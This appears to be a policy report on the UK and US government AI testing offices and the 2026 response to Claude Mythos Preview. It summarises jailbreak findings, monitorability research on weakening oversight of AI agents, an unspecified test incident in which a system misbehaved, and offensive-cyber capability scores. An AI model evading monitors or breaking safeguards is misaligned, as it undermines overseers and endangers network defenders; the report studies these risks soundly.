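Hogarth had funding before he had a team, so the taskforce could recruit dozens of people without waiting for the next budget. It could also tell candidates that the government had already committed the money.

The UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* says Hogarth would report directly to the Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary. The taskforce was modelled on the Vaccine Taskforce, which bought Britain's Covid-19 vaccines in 2020 and could take decisions that would normally have passed through several departments. Its first director, Ollie Ilott, had run the Prime Minister's domestic private office, according to techUK's *Frontier AI Taskforce*. People in that job learn whom to call when another department is slow to provide a building or a security clearance.

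The institute's connection to the prime minister has outlasted Sunak. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, has also been the Prime Minister's AI adviser, and Henry de Zoete, one of its two current directors, advised Sunak on AI. On 30 November 2026, de Zoete and his fellow director, Burnikell, published their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), writing to Burnham rather than to the minister in charge of their department. Burnham appeared before a parliamentary committee that day to talk about AI, and The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported the institute's warning that current safety methods have "significant limitations", with no reliable proof that they will work for more powerful systems. Few offices of this size can get a technical finding to a prime minister so directly,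 but an office that depends on one politician's interest risks losing much of its influence when that politician loses interest.

Pay was another exception to normal practice. In 2025 the institute advertised research posts at up to £145,000 a year. More than half of the top salary was a special allowance for technical skills, added to an ordinary civil service wage. Leading AI companies pay several times as much, so the institute still needed people who would accept a large pay cut, though the allowance made the cut smaller. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) lists among its contributors Geoffrey Irving, who led safety research at Google DeepMind, and Christopher Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist who had also worked there. The institute also opened an office in San Francisco, close to most of the companies whose models it tests and to many of the people it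 would like to hire.

Researchers who leave a company for the government also expect enough computing power. The taskforce at first borrowed computing power from the Prime Minister's data science team. It then helped establish Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol that opened in July 2025, and the institute now has priority access to more than £1.5 billion of public computing. This lets its testers run the longer attempts that sometimes reveal abilities a short test misses.

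The institute had links with the security agencies from the beginning. The director of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, joined the taskforce's advisory board in 2023. GCHQ's former chief AI officer, Adam Beaumont, was the institute's interim director in early 2026, according to the encyclopedia entry *AI Security Institute*. GCHQ also includes the National Cyber Security Centre, which advises British companies and public bodies on defending their networks. If the institute finds that a new model can break into a common type of server, the centre is therefore a natural body to warn, and it already has the contacts to pass the warning on.

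Britain has fewer such defenders in biology, and the October 2026 package is meant to add some. It includes £165 million for biosecurity, of which £100 million is for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats. A further £70 million is for a centre that will search critical infrastructure for software flaws. HM Treasury says that OpenAI and Anthropic will support the laboratory with up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The credits come from two companies whose models the institute tests and, though not for the institute, are worth more than three years of its planned budget. A government that relies on such gifts for its defences may find it harder to publish unwelcome test results about the donors.

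### Access without a legal right

British law does not require developers to give the institute access to their models. In June 2023 Sunak announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to give his government early or priority access for research. In its third progress report, in February 2024, the AI Safety Institute reported that it had begun testing advanced models before deployment.

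Politico reported in April 2024 that only Google DeepMind had allowed the institute to do anything close to pre-release testing, five months after companies had endorsed the idea at Bletchley Park. Meta's Nick Clegg objected to repeating such testing in one country after another, and Anthropic's Jack Clark called it a nice idea that was very difficult to implement.

Cooperation then improved. The institute tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June 2024. Later that year, it and the US centre jointly tested an updated version of the model and OpenAI's o1, though they cautioned that their time and resources had been limited. But Google told TIME in 2025 that it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with the institute only after releasing the model that March. The institute had access to Gemini 3 before its release eight months later.

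The public usually cannot tell which models the institute saw in time. After the Gemini 3 release, an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the same access to their latest models. The AI minister replied in a written answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026), that the government does not give a "running commentary" on models being tested. Some secrecy is reasonable before a launch, since naming a model would reveal a company's plans, but the case for it is much weaker once the model is on sale. A list of released models, with the number of days the institute had for each, would expose no trade secrets, and companies that gave late access would have to explain why.

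Companies have several reasons to cooperate. The institute can offer them security knowledge they lack, particularly on weapons, where the relevant facts are often secret. It also finds faults that they would prefer to hear about privately. OpenAI said in September 2025 that the institute's testers had sent it more than a dozen detailed reports on weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI had given the testers versions of its models with some protections removed, and access to the hidden reasoning of its safety monitor. Working with a respected tester is also good publicity, and it may persuade ministers that a law is unnecessary.

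These reasons are strongest when testing places little burden on the company. They weaken if a finding would delay a profitable launch, and a race between developers makes any delay more damaging. In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some testers were getting far less time with models before release, even as the models were becoming harder to measure. The institute also depends on the American government's goodwill, because most of the companies it works with are American. According to MLex, a House of Commons science committee believes recent US restrictions on advanced models showed how Britain could lose access to critical technologies, even when an ally controls them.

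### What the tests have found

DSIT says the institute has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models. The institute repeats similar tests on successive models, which covers much of what the 2024 American plan called continuous monitoring, though only for models it can access.

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 gathered two years of these results. Testers sort cyber tasks by the experience a human would need. Early in 2024 the best models completed just over 10% of apprentice-level tasks on average, and by late 2025 they completed about half. During 2025 the institute tested the first model that could finish any of the expert-level tasks, which normally require more than ten years' experience. It also compared tasks by how long they take a skilled person, and estimated that the length of cyber task a model could complete alone was doubling roughly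 every eight months. At that pace, the length would grow from one hour to eight in two years.

Such a trend helps defenders by giving them a date to prepare for, but it is less certain than a single test result. The tasks are puzzles in simulated systems, and a score on them does not translate directly into the number of companies an attacker could break into. The institute's next important cyber result came from a more realistic exercise, a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network that would have taken a human expert an estimated 20 hours. It published the results in April 2026, within a week of Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview took over the whole network in three of its ten attempts, which no earlier model had done even once, and completed 22 steps on average. The simulated company had no security staff defending it, so the result applies more to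 weakly defended networks than to a well-guarded bank.

In biology, the Trends Report covers the practical help a model could give beginners and scientists. One study asked people without expertise to write a laboratory plan for viral recovery, which means recreating a virus from its genetic sequence. Those who used AI models were almost five times as likely to produce a workable plan as those who had only the internet. In another test, models diagnosed problems in laboratory experiments, and the best scored up to 90% higher than specialists with doctorates. Carrying out a workable plan also takes manual skill and materials. But the first study compared people with and without AI models, which is better evidence of added danger than a model's score on a written exam.

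The institute also tests safeguards against misuse by trying to break them. In every system it tested, it found universal jailbreaks, which work across a wide range of harmful requests. For biological misuse, expert testers needed about ten minutes to break one model's safeguards and more than seven hours to break those of another model released six months later. A company that invests in safeguards can therefore give defenders some time, but safeguards can't be relied on to stop a determined expert.

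One of the report's most practical findings for a warning office is its estimate that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, trail the best closed models by four to eight months. Safeguards on a closed model no longer protect anyone once an open model has the same ability. If the institute finds a dangerous ability on the day a closed model comes out, health agencies and network operators may have only about half a year before they have to assume that attackers can use it freely. Testing before release adds a few weeks, and seeing a model partway through its training could add months.

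Companies increasingly use AI models as agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, and often have a second model review the agent's actions and written reasoning and block harmful steps. In May 2026 the institute described how this oversight might erode, and it then tracked the properties that the oversight depends on during its pre-deployment tests. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported the institute's newest finding, that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than expected. The change also affects the institute's own work, because testers read a model's reasoning to work out whether it failed a task or only appeared to. The institute runs dangerous tests and needs the same containment that it recommends to companies, and Taylor and colleagues mention an incident during its testing in which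 a system did not behave as intended.

These findings have clearly influenced ministers' language, but their effect on the budget is harder to show. The Trends Report described very rapid progress in December 2025, and the large budget increase came ten months later, after a year of public incidents. Both the institute's evidence and the headlines may have influenced the Treasury's decision.

### The case for a statute

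Labour came to power in July 2024 having promised binding rules for the companies that develop the most powerful models. Ministers began drafting a bill, and the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* discussed it while they were preparing it. The campaign group ControlAI says the government had also promised to make the AI Security Institute a statutory body. Parliament had passed no such law by December 2026. Narayan had told MPs in April that year that the vast majority of AI systems should be regulated where people use them, with the AI Security Institute supplying evidence about the risks.

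Pressure for regulation grew over the following months. In July the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches data and AI policy, praised the institute's technical work but said it was disconnected from regulatory action. It wanted a regulator that could compel access to models, set conditions for their release and intervene when someone identified a harm, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). In August Narayan told Reuters that he would look at compulsory testing if it became the right way to protect the public, according to ITPro's *Reports*. On 14 September the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) called for a new AI bill and a single regulator able to enforce it. Nine days later Narayan (2026) wrote to another committee that he was keeping "the full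 range of potential interventions under consideration".

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee made the argument most relevant to early warning in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November after a hearing with four developers and the institute. The report says that voluntary cooperation has enabled the institute's "invaluable work" but guarantees very little. A developer may withhold a new model from the institute until after its release, keep quiet about an incident, or go ahead when the institute's safety assessment is worse than its own. At least three of the ten gaps the committee found in British law directly affect a monitoring office: no power to obtain models, no compulsory incident reporting and weak protection for whistleblowers.

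The lack of a statute has harmed the institute less so far than the American experience might suggest. The US reporting duty ended on a new president's first day. The British institute has worked under three prime ministers from two parties, and its headcount kept growing after the change of government. But this continuity depends on agreement between the parties, which could end. A statute would not have protected the institute's budget, as the cuts planned for America's counterterrorism centre show.

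A legal right of access would add more than legal permanence would. It would be most useful when a company has a worrying result and a launch date, because that is when voluntary cooperation is most likely to fail. But Parliament can grant only part of that right because, as the committee acknowledges, most of the leading models are made by firms based in the United States and China, beyond Britain's jurisdiction. A law could forbid these firms to sell an untested model in Britain, but a company could launch elsewhere first, and attackers abroad would then have the model before British testers did. The law would be easier to enforce against Google DeepMind, which is based in London. Anyone can test Chinese open-weight models without permission after release, but by then nobody can recall them.

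If the institute became the regulator, as ControlAI proposes, OpenAI might hesitate to hand over versions of its models with protections removed. It seems better to have a separate regulator with a narrow power to demand access and the institute as its technical adviser. This arrangement would need clear rules about which findings the institute must pass to the regulator, or companies would soon treat the two bodies as one.

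*We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 30 November 2026) set out Burnham's call for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI systems. Britain wants to secure this agreement through the G20 group of large economies, which it will chair in 2027. Burnham indicated that these international principles should come before a dedicated British bill. That order makes sense for rules about how companies build AI, since Britain cannot impose them alone. It is less convincing for access and incident reports, since California and New York have passed their own reporting laws without waiting for a treaty. A similar British law would give the Prime Minister something concrete to offer other governments.

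### Japan's smaller institute

Japan set up an AI Safety Institute in February 2024, three months after Britain. As in Britain, the executive created it, but the Japanese government placed it inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body that already handled software standards and cybersecurity. About a dozen ministries and agencies shared in directing it. Its early work was mainly guidance. In September 2024, for example, it published one guide on what to check when evaluating an AI system's safety and another on how to test a system by attacking it.

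This was a sensible way for a small staff to spread good practice among Japanese companies, but it gave the government much less early warning. Japan's institute had no equivalent of the £100 million start-up fund or of Hogarth's direct line to the Prime Minister. In August 2026 Narayan said Britain shared its access to unreleased frontier models only with the United States. In December 2025 the Japanese government decided to double the institute's staff quickly and to aim eventually for about 200 people, a figure it chose to match the British institute.

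## The US centre for AI testing, 2023 to 2026

The United States announced an AI testing body in November 2023, in the same week as Britain. Over the next three years, the US body did similar work to the British institute with far less money. By late 2026, its staff could still produce a good evaluation within weeks of a model's release, but the office had no permanent director and no settled right to publish its findings.

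### Three names and six tasks

The Commerce Department announced the US AI Safety Institute two days after President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, and placed it inside NIST, the federal standards institute. Its early work was to write guidelines, develop tests for dangerous capabilities and organise cooperation with companies and foreign governments. NIST's authority to measure and test AI comes from statutes, so this work could continue after President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

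Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the office the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. In the department's statement he complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. The statement gave the centre six tasks:

- write guidelines on securing AI systems and help industry draft voluntary standards
- make voluntary agreements with developers, and lead unclassified tests of abilities that may threaten national security
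- compare American and foreign systems
- look for backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' systems
- develop and run tests with the defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies
- oppose unnecessary foreign regulation of American technology

The centre is a monitoring office because of its second task, which directs staff to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". A model that could break into power stations would plainly pose such a risk. Loss of control fits less well, because a sceptical official could call it speculative. The 2024 memo by Kraprayoon and colleagues proposed that the institute handle that risk until a more suitable body was found, but none of the six tasks mentions it.

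The sixth task is an odd one for a testing centre, because foreign governments could use a finding that an American model can help someone design a pathogen as an argument for regulating that model.

In 2026 the centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), amid a change of vocabulary across the government. Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026) mentions an executive order that told agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". By 30 September NIST had retitled its general AI page, which dates from 2017, *Super intelligence*. NIST's page of the same name as the centre lists the tasks of June 2025 almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". The 2026 change altered little except the name, unlike the 2025 change, which altered the office's purpose.

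### What companies have agreed to

The institute signed memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic on 29 August 2024, according to a timeline by the EA Crux Project, a private wiki. Under these agreements, the companies would give the institute access to major new models before and after release, and both sides would study the models' risks and how to reduce them. Such a memorandum normally records what the parties intend to do. If a company hands over a model too late for a proper test, the government cannot fine it or delay the launch.

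In May 2026 the centre made similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Its director, Chris Fall, said the agreements would help it expand its work "at a critical moment", according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Later that month the Commerce Department deleted the description of the three agreements from its website without explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The deletion made it harder for outsiders to check what the companies had accepted, though it did not necessarily cancel the agreements.

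Transformer also points out that nobody in the federal government or at the leading AI companies is legally required to listen to the centre. A developer could release a model the day after the centre warned that it was dangerous, and CISA could ignore the warning too.

Voluntary access has still produced useful results. In July 2026 the centre published scores for Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 that its staff had obtained with the system-level safeguards switched off. Ordinary customers cannot remove these safeguards, which include the filters that block dangerous answers, so Anthropic and OpenAI must have given the centre special versions or permissions. With the safeguards on, testers would partly have been measuring how often the models refused to answer.

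The centre may gain stronger leverage from government purchasing. NIST reports an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for other agencies, to help evaluate models for USAi, a federal AI platform. A company that wants federal customers has a commercial reason to cooperate. But agencies usually buy products that are already on sale, so testing at that stage would seldom give early warning.

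### The TRAINS taskforce

The centre's staff know how to test models, but much of the knowledge needed to interpret the results is secret and held by other agencies. A tester in the Commerce Department may get a model to discuss the design of a nuclear device but need someone at an Energy Department weapons laboratory to judge whether the answer is right.

In November 2024 the Commerce Department set up the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), chaired by the institute, to bring such people together. Its first members came from the defence, energy, homeland security and health departments, and included the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA. They were to share specialists and equipment, devise new tests and assess risks jointly. The taskforce continued after the change of president and later grew.

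It is uncertain whether the taskforce still does much. The centre's page still lists joint evaluations with other agencies as a task but does not name the taskforce. In June 2026 Executive Order 14409 directed the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities, so two of the taskforce's original members now have another channel for the most urgent part of its work. The National CIO Review's *Federal AI Standards Director Resigns Three Months After Appointment* notes that the White House did not list the centre among the participants in "Gold Eagle", its new clearinghouse for software flaws. The taskforce probably still exists, and it may still matter for biological and nuclear risks, which the order's cyber measures do not cover.

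### How the centre tested GLM-5.2

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) shows how the office can test a model without needing anyone's permission. Z.ai, a company in Beijing, released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model on 16 June 2026, and the centre's staff downloaded it and ran it on their own cloud servers. They used the compressed version that Z.ai appeared to offer its users and checked their set-up by reproducing two of the company's published results.

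They then gave the model nine ability tests. The most relevant is ExploitBench, which uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. For each flaw, the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixed the flaw, and tries to build the most powerful attack it can. Its progress is measured by sixteen milestones, from triggering a crash to running any code the attacker chooses, and the score is the percentage of milestones reached. CTF-Archive has 285 difficult hacking puzzles. In PortBench, which the centre wrote and keeps private, the model has to rewrite working programs in another programming language.

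| Test (scores in %) | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (attack code) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive (hacking puzzles) | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |

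GLM-5.2 nearly matched the American models on science questions but fell far behind them at writing attack code. An office that relied on exam-style tests would have seen almost no gap.

To compare models across many tests, the centre used a method based on item response theory, which psychologists developed for school examinations. The method estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each task, both in points on one scale. A rise of 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten:

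odds of success = 10^((ability − difficulty) / 400)

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of completing it, and one whose ability is 400 points higher has about a 91% chance. The method also works when a model has taken only some of the tests. By this measure, GLM-5.2 was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and its cyber abilities resembled those of Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. It was therefore about six months behind the American models overall and four months behind in cyber. Both gaps were within the four to eight months that the British institute had estimated for open models in general.

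The centre's private software test, which no company could have trained on, was a useful check on the developer's claims. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but the centre found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on this test.

The results on safeguards were mixed. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, even when testers added a known jailbreak. But it refused none of ten ExploitBench tasks, which ask for working attack code without stating a criminal purpose. It also answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models. The centre cautioned that anyone running an open-weight model can remove its safeguards, so these results show only how easy it is to misuse the model through prompts.

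The reported margins of error look too small for some purposes. The centre scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on ExploitBench, plus or minus 0.9 points. Six days after that report came out, the centre scored the same model at 24% on the same test in another assessment. The margin probably reflects variation between repeated runs, not the effect of a different set-up or selection of flaws. Neither figure would change a defender's plans, and a two-point rise should not cause alarm.

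The centre finished assessing GLM-5.2 on 8 July, 22 days after the model's release, and NIST published the *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) on 17 July. By then attackers had been able to download the model for a month. A network operator could still use the report to judge what an amateur with a good computer might now attempt.

The centre's next report came closer to real early warning. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 as an online service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The American and British testers issued a joint assessment on 23 July, four days before that deadline. According to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), they had Kimi K3 attempt the simulated 32-step attack on a company network that the British institute had used to test Mythos Preview in April. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared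 with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, so it could take over a small, badly defended network on its own once given access. Because the assessment was done quickly, its estimate of the model's overall cyber ability relied on ExploitBench alone.

### What stopped in June 2026

Both reports came out after the White House had supposedly stopped the centre from publishing. The Wall Street Journal broke that story on 9 June 2026. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the Journal's report that officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told the centre to pause public reports on its reviews of AI models while the government carried out Trump's new executive order. Trump had signed the order on 2 June, so the instruction most likely came between then and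 9 June. The centre was expected to keep testing models internally and working with other agencies.

The centre published its last evaluation before the pause on 1 May. It found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, was about eight months behind the leading American models (Digital Watch, *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*). The centre's report on GLM-5.2 came 38 days after the Journal's story, and it later assessed the model's successor, GLM-5.3. By early December the centre had also issued practices for handling incidents during training and testing, and a draft guide to measuring how much a model helps someone carry out a harmful task. The public can comment on the draft until February 2027.

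The centre still publishes evaluations of Chinese models, so ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from 8 November, is too broad in stating that the centre "has stopped publishing its research". The pause either ended for Chinese models within about six weeks or never applied to them. In late 2024 the centre and its British counterpart published joint tests of models from Anthropic and OpenAI, but every model evaluation that NIST lists since June 2025 is of a Chinese model. The centre had therefore stopped publishing separate reports on American models a year before the White House intervened, and the instruction may have made an existing practice a rule. American models still appear in the reports as comparisons, which is how outsiders know Mythos Preview's score on ExploitBench.

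Nobody outside the government can say whether the pause is over. It was supposed to last while officials carried out the order. *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) reported in September that the White House had finished the order's testing framework in August but had not released it.

The centre's reports on Chinese models have also become narrower. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* covered censorship in 2025, and Trump's AI Action Plan directed the centre to study whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party positions. The GLM-5.2 report has no section on either subject. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with China, wrote to Lutnick in August to ask whether the centre would test for propaganda in future. A monitoring office loses little by leaving out censorship, which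 is not a dual-use capability. The lack of a public reason for the omission is more worrying, since a finding about attack code could be left out in the same way.

Budd (2026), a Republican senator from North Carolina, had complained earlier, asking Cairncross and the White House science director on 26 June to let the centre publish its research "to the extent possible". He agreed that the NSA should work on the security of leading models, but argued that open findings help other researchers and steer businesses away from unsafe Chinese products. There is also a good case for some secrecy, because a detailed account of how an American model breaks into a particular system could help an attacker. The GLM-5.2 report avoids this problem by giving methods and scores but leaving out working attacks. The centre could publish similar reports on American models once they are on sale.

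### Money and directors

The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to ABC News. Congress gave it roughly the same amount for 2024, before it had signed any testing agreements. Kraprayoon and colleagues assumed $400,000 per employee for their reporting office. At that rate, the centre's budget would pay for 25 people and leave nothing for computing. Even Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told lawmakers that the centre would benefit from more resources (FedScoop, *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, 2026).

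Skilled staff have partly made up for the centre's lack of money. Transformer describes them as some of the strongest technical people in Washington. It names Paul Christiano, who once led work on aligning models at OpenAI, as the centre's head of AI safety. An office this small depends heavily on such people, and ABC News mentions departures.

The centre's leadership changed repeatedly in 2026. In April it appointed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, as director, and the White House had him removed after four days. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic, then in a dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models. Caution is reasonable when a tester recently worked for a company whose models he will judge, but the usual remedy is to keep him away from decisions about that company. The government must also have known his employment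 history when it hired him.

Fall took over and resigned after about three months. *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) dates the confirmation to 20 July. Khanna's letter cites reports that the White House had forced him out too, but also calls his departure a resignation. Arvind Raman became acting head while remaining NIST's director, and the centre still had no permanent director in November.

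The testers finished the Kimi K3 report three days after the news of Fall's resignation, so the vacancy did not stop technical work. It probably does more harm to negotiations, such as persuading a company to hand over its next model two weeks earlier or arguing with the Treasury over who tests what, because a part-time acting head has less time and standing for them.

### Inside a standards institute

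NIST mostly does measurement work and has long helped companies agree on voluntary standards. It does not regulate anyone. As the 2024 plan predicted, this helps an office that relies on voluntary access. In June 2026, OpenAI asked the government to strengthen the centre, which it would have been less likely to do if the centre were a regulator.

A standards institute is also good at working out what a score means. The centre and NIST's information technology laboratory wrote *New Report* on the statistics of AI evaluations. *New Report* urges testers to state the statistical model behind their results. For example, if an AI model solves 40% of 285 hacking puzzles, the uncertainty is much smaller for a claim about those puzzles than for a claim about hacking in general. Officials who use a score to decide whether to warn a power company need to know which claim it supports.

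The drawbacks are mostly limits on the centre's authority, which make it a weak coordinator in the terms of the 2024 plan, though a capable finder. It leads only unclassified evaluations, so the most sensitive findings belong to agencies that can choose whether to involve it. It cannot order a company to hand over a model or another agency to respond.

The centre also answers to Commerce, whose leaders promote American industry and negotiate on trade. A former State Department official who led AI diplomacy there wrote in Just Security in August 2026 that the centre had tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release in January 2025, but that the results stayed inside the government for months because Commerce's leaders could not decide what to do with them. This is one official's recollection, but it suggests that slow approval was delaying findings well before the White House ordered a pause.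 In that case, a fixed deadline for passing results to other agencies would have helped, but more testers would not have.

### The move towards the White House

The Associated Press wrote in November that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre but said in a statement that Trump had formally established his Super Intelligence Force, a group that coordinates AI policy.

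Critics fear that political staff will alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the agency that she hoped such powerful institutions would have nonpartisan or bipartisan experts. The critics have reasonable grounds, since in 2026 the White House removed one director and stopped some publications. Informal reporting adds to the problem, because a formal reporting line would at least leave a record of who asked for a change to a report and who approved it.

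Others expect the centre to gain prominence and perhaps money. Britain's experience partly supports this view, because direct access to the prime minister helped its institute grow. The American centre has not had a comparable audience for its warnings. But the British institute also had a large budget from the start, and it publishes results on the models of companies that its ministers are courting. The American centre has been asked to move closer to political power without either advantage, and by November it had received no extra money.

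The critics have the stronger case for now, because the interference has already happened and the benefits are still only hoped for. A written rule letting the centre's director publish scores for any model on public sale, without anyone else's approval, would remove much of the danger and still let the White House hear the results first.

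## The federal response to Claude Mythos Preview in 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at breaking into computers that the company kept it off general sale. The announcement tested coordination between federal agencies. The test was easy in one respect, because Anthropic had found the capability itself, told the government and held the model back. Even so, CISA, the agency that helps hospitals, banks and power companies protect their networks, waited about nine weeks for full access.

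### A jump by some measures, a trend by others

Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found flaws in the Firefox browser, but when asked to turn them into working attacks, it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, report that Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times when they repeated the experiment. They also ran both models against about a thousand open-source projects and graded the worst crash each could cause on a five-level severity scale. Opus 4.6 reached the third level once and went no higher. Mythos Preview reached the fifth, complete control of the program, on ten fully patched targets.

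Users needed little security expertise to develop attacks with the model. Anthropic engineers with no security training set it to look for serious flaws overnight and had a working attack the next day. The company had not trained it specifically for hacking. Its hacking ability came from general improvements in programming and reasoning, so an office that monitored only models built for security work would have missed this ability.

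Outside testing largely supported the developer's claims about the model's power, which the developer had commercial reasons to make. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports a 73% success rate on expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* draws on about fifteen public benchmarks and concludes that the model is a major advance in writing attack code. The Institute noted that its simulated networks did not penalise the model for setting off alarms. The model also failed to complete a simulated attack on industrial equipment, but it got stuck among the ordinary office computers, so the result shows little about its ability to attack the equipment itself.

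Whether all this amounts to a sudden jump depends on the measure. In the British institute's 32-step attack on a company network, Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and Mythos Preview completed 22. That rise of 19 percentage points would have narrowly failed to trigger an alarm set at 20 points. But the share of attempts that took over the whole network rose from zero to 30%, which would have triggered it, so an office that tracked only average progress could have missed a major cyber result.

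Existing defences were inadequate. Flaws had become easy to find, but people still had to check and repair them. When Anthropic announced the model, software maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential flaws it had found. The company had hired security contractors to check each serious report before sending it out, because maintainers could not cope with thousands of unchecked reports. The contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of the 198 reports they had reviewed.

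### Anthropic as coordinator

Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview through a programme described in its *Project Glasswing* (2026). It gave the model to eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software, all for defensive work. Anthropic also promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) gives the model's skill at writing attacks as one of the main reasons for avoiding a general release.

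In June Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations to the programme, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*. In October it moved the existing members into a wider scheme with three levels of access, which security teams can apply for.

In the 2024 reporting plan's terms, Anthropic was both finder and coordinator. It decided which defenders to tell first, and it chose sensibly, since a patch from Microsoft or the Linux Foundation protects millions of machines. But a company knows its customers and fellow technology firms better than it knows rural hospitals or water utilities. Anthropic itself suggested that an independent body linking companies and government might eventually be better suited to the work.

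### Who in government knew what, and when

The public record allows a fairly exact timeline, although some dates are approximate.

- March: Anthropic's researchers carried out about a month of tests. Many partners had been using the model for several weeks by the time of the announcement.
- 7 April: Anthropic announced the model and disclosed "ongoing discussions" with US officials about its abilities in attack and defence. No federal agency was among the named launch partners.
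- The following days: the White House hastily formed a task force of several agencies, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chief executives to an impromptu meeting, according to the Institute for Progress, a think tank.
- 21 April: Axios' *Scoop* (2026) revealed that CISA had no access. The NSA was using the model, the US centre was reportedly testing it, and the Treasury was negotiating for it.
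- 21 May: President Trump was due to sign an executive order on AI security but put it off. Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) attributes the delay to concerns about regulation.
- 2 June: Trump signed the order.
- About 8 to 12 June: CISA received full access, which Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026) reported around a week later.
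- 12 June: the government used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The company restored them on 30 June after reaching an agreement with officials.

CISA knew about the danger. An Anthropic official told Axios in April that the company had briefed both CISA and the Commerce Department. But an agency needs the model itself to search its own networks for the flaws the model can find, or to work out which of them most threaten a power company.

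The US centre may have started testing before 7 April, since its 2024 agreement with Anthropic provided for access before release, but Axios gives no starting date. Even if the centre had results in March, CISA's position two weeks after the announcement shows that the government's testers were poorly connected to its main civilian cyber defence agency.

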